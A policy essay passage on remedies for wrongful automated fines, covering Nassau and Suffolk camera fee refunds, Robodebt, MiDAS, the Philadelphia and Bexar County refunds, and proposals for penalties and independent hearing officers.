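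The rule gives governments some certainty about money they have already spent, but it works badly for automated fines. People can protest a fee printed on a ticket, but not a faulty trigger speed or an altered score cut-off that they don't know about. A legislature could solve this by treating every payment of an automated fine as made under protest.

Rademaker also declined to let the case proceed as a class action for all the drivers who had paid. Suffolk's judge did allow one, and the Newsday editorial *Nassau should pay for ticket fee grab* (2026) treats this difference as central to Nassau's strategy. A county can afford to keep fighting over a few hundred dollars owed to one driver, but it has a reason to settle if it may owe millions of drivers.

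Nassau's dependence on the money makes a settlement harder. Howard Kopel, the presiding officer of its legislature, said refunds "would destroy the fiscal stability of the county".

Some legislators in neighboring Suffolk anticipated this problem. They had proposed bills to end the fee and to set the money aside, according to the current presiding officer, Anthony Piccirillo, who is quoted in *Suffolk OKs $60 million in bonds to cover red light ticket refund* (Werkmeister, 2026). Setting the money aside would have kept the budget from depending on it. A duty to set fees aside could begin only once a court had found that a case deserved to proceed, so that weak lawsuits wouldn't freeze a city's revenue. In Nassau, it could have begun in 2019, when the appeals court revived the lawsuit, five years before the county stopped charging the fees.

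### What collective remedies have cost

| Case | Amount collected | Amount returned or promised | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | A$751 million | All of it, plus A$587 million | Lawsuits |
| MiDAS | Not fully known | About $21 million, plus a $20 million settlement | Lawsuits and a review by the agency |
| Suffolk County | About $91 million | Up to $57.5 million, including legal fees | Class action |
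| Nassau County | At least $216 million, by its budgets | Nothing so far | Lawsuit still on appeal |
| Chicago, 2.9-second rule | Up to $7.7 million | No general refund | Hearing officers ended the rule |
| Philadelphia, missing sign | $1.25 million | All of it | The agency's own decision |
| Bexar County | $11,480 | All of it | Attorney general's opinion |

Robodebt cost its deployer, the Australian government, the most. In 2019, in a case that Deanna Amato brought, the government conceded that averaged income could not establish her debt. It later agreed to repay the money it had collected, and it settled a class action for A$112 million. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The two settlements added about 78 cents to every dollar it refunded.

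Michigan fought the MiDAS lawsuit for years. In 2022 the state's supreme court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people could sue the state for money when it violated their constitutional rights in this way. The state then settled for $20 million, less than a seventh of what the agency's penalty fund had held in 2016.

Suffolk's settlement could leave the county with most of its illegal fees. Drivers can get up to $36 for each $30 fee, but only if they file a claim by December 8, 2026. The county keeps whatever remains of the $45 million set aside for them. The $91 million it collected is about 3 million fees. If drivers claim for a tenth of them, Suffolk will pay drivers about $11 million and the lawyers $12.5 million, and keep roughly $68 million. Full repayment with the 9 percent annual interest that Raimondo expected would have cost the county about $160 million,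 assuming it collected the fees evenly over the decade.

The county is borrowing the money over five years, so residents who never ran a red light will help pay for it, but the officials who kept the fee will not. A large penalty that comes a decade late probably has little influence on the people choosing a threshold today.

The next large case on Long Island concerns school bus cameras in the Town of Hempstead, Nassau County. Velásquez and Guion (2026) report in *Class action lawsuit on Hempstead town school bus camera tickets can proceed* that the town issued about 115,000 tickets in school districts that had not joined the program, a step state law required. In November 2026 a judge let the drivers who received those tickets sue as a group, along with drivers ticketed on county roads and drivers whose tickets listed the wrong location.

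Fines start at $250, so the 115,000 tickets were worth at least $28.8 million if everyone paid. The town keeps 55 percent and the contractor, BusPatrol, gets the rest. If a court made the town refund everything and BusPatrol kept its share, the town would repay $250 on each ticket after receiving only $137.50, a loss of $112.50. That would penalize the town while BusPatrol profited from every unlawful ticket. A contract should require the contractor to return its share too.

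According to the drivers' lawyers, the tickets don't show whether the bus was working for a participating district, so a driver with a complete defense could not have known it. Chicago's notices printed the yellow time, which was much more helpful to drivers preparing a defense.

LaGrone (2026) reports in *Lawsuits over school bus and school speed zone camera tickets face setbacks* that class actions in Florida have also met with dismissals and delays while the fines continue to accumulate.

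### Refunding people who never appealed

Philadelphia dealt with its error more simply. State law requires signs that warn drivers of the speed limit and the camera, but a construction crew knocked one down on North Broad Street. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *PPA voided more than 23,000 tickets due to missing street sign* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia Parking Authority (PPA) canceled all 23,195 tickets from the period when the sign was missing.

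Drivers had already paid 12,214 of the tickets. The authority told them about the mistake by mail and refunded them through their original method of payment (PhillyVoice, 2026). They did not have to fill in a form or prove anything. If the authority had waited for appeals, a driver who knew about the sign could have had the ticket canceled, but few drivers would have gone back to look for it.

The authority had less to lose than Nassau because fine revenue beyond the program's cost pays for transportation projects led by the state. That may have made a full refund easier, but the sum was also far smaller, and the missing sign was hard to dispute.

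Automatic refunds did not prevent the error from growing. An employee on a routine check reported the missing sign in mid-January, but the camera ran until April 22 because officials didn't realize that nobody had switched it off. The authority says it has since changed its procedures. It also refunded about $800,000 in 2012 after putting up warning signs late at another intersection, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Anyone who reports such a fault should be able to suspend tickets from that camera immediately, and the evidence should be held until someone decides whether the tickets are valid.

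Bexar County, Texas, stopped much sooner. A constable's office there used a camera system to mail speeding tickets in February and March 2025. The local court stopped processing the tickets when it learned that prosecutors had asked the state attorney general whether the system was legal, according to the San Antonio Report. The system had run for about six weeks and produced 516 tickets. The Texas Association of Counties' *AG Opinions and Requests* (2026) records that the attorney general later concluded constables had no authority to issue speeding tickets this way.

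The county approved $11,480 in refunds and began dismissing all the tickets. But 57 drivers had already paid, taken a safety course or entered a deferral program. For 31 of them, the county also had to ask the state to reverse convictions on their driving records, and it was still waiting for an answer in June 2026. A refund should therefore come with a correction to every record the charge affected.

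The contractor had supplied the equipment free, and county commissioners said they had not known about it. Requiring their approval even for free equipment would have given the county's lawyers a chance to object. One of those lawyers said an attorney general's opinion had already addressed the issue.

### Making an error cost more than it earned

A refund alone only takes back the fine, and only if someone discovers the error. With a $100 fine that costs $20 to handle, as in the earlier example, wrongful tickets are profitable on average unless the chance of discovery is above 80 percent. A penalty of $300 per ticket on top of the refund lowers that figure to 20 percent.

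Whoever controls the setting should pay the penalty quickly and from their own budget. A deduction from a contractor's next invoice meets both conditions, provided the city makes it. For a city's own mistakes, the penalty could go to the drivers as interest and a fixed sum for their trouble, because the city would keep the money if it went into the general fund.

Penalties can also discourage a deployer that finds its own mistake, as Philadelphia did, from admitting it. Lawmakers could set a small penalty for errors that the deployer reports and corrects within, say, 60 days, and a much larger one for errors that somebody else finds.

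### Hearings that can change a setting

Individual appeals revealed the flaw in Robodebt before the lawsuits did. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, set aside several debts because averaged income did not prove that people owed the money. The government did not appeal, but it kept averaging income. Tribunal decisions at that level were not published, so other people with the same kind of debt could not easily learn about them. Later that year, Carney's appointment was not renewed, possibly for unrelated reasons.

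Chicago's hearing officers had more influence, partly because drivers' advocates and reporters attended a hearing and publicized what Sussman said. Deployers should have to follow a ruling even when no reporter attends the hearing.

One remedy is an "apply or appeal" rule. Once hearing officers had accepted the same objection in, say, ten cases, the deployer would have 30 days either to apply the result to every similar charge, including those already paid, or to ask a higher court to overrule it. In Chicago this would have forced a decision about all 77,000 tickets. In Australia it would have brought averaging before a court about two years earlier. The deployer could still argue that the hearing officers were wrong, as Chicago believed.

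For this to work, the hearings department has to record the reason for each dismissal, the camera or model version, the date and the relevant settings. It should publish monthly totals by reason and location. Chicago held about 18,000 hearings in 2023, so this would mean adding a few fields to an existing form.

The hearing officers also need protection from the deployer's influence. A state could appoint them for fixed terms, pay them the same whatever they decide and fund them with a fee per camera, as with auditors. England and Wales have a similar system outside London. Councils there fund the Traffic Penalty Tribunal through a small levy on the penalty notices they issue. The levy doesn't depend on who wins, but the tribunal's income rises with the number of notices. A fee per camera would avoid this. If a deployer offers the officers training on a disputed setting, it should take place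 in an open hearing, where someone representing the drivers can respond.
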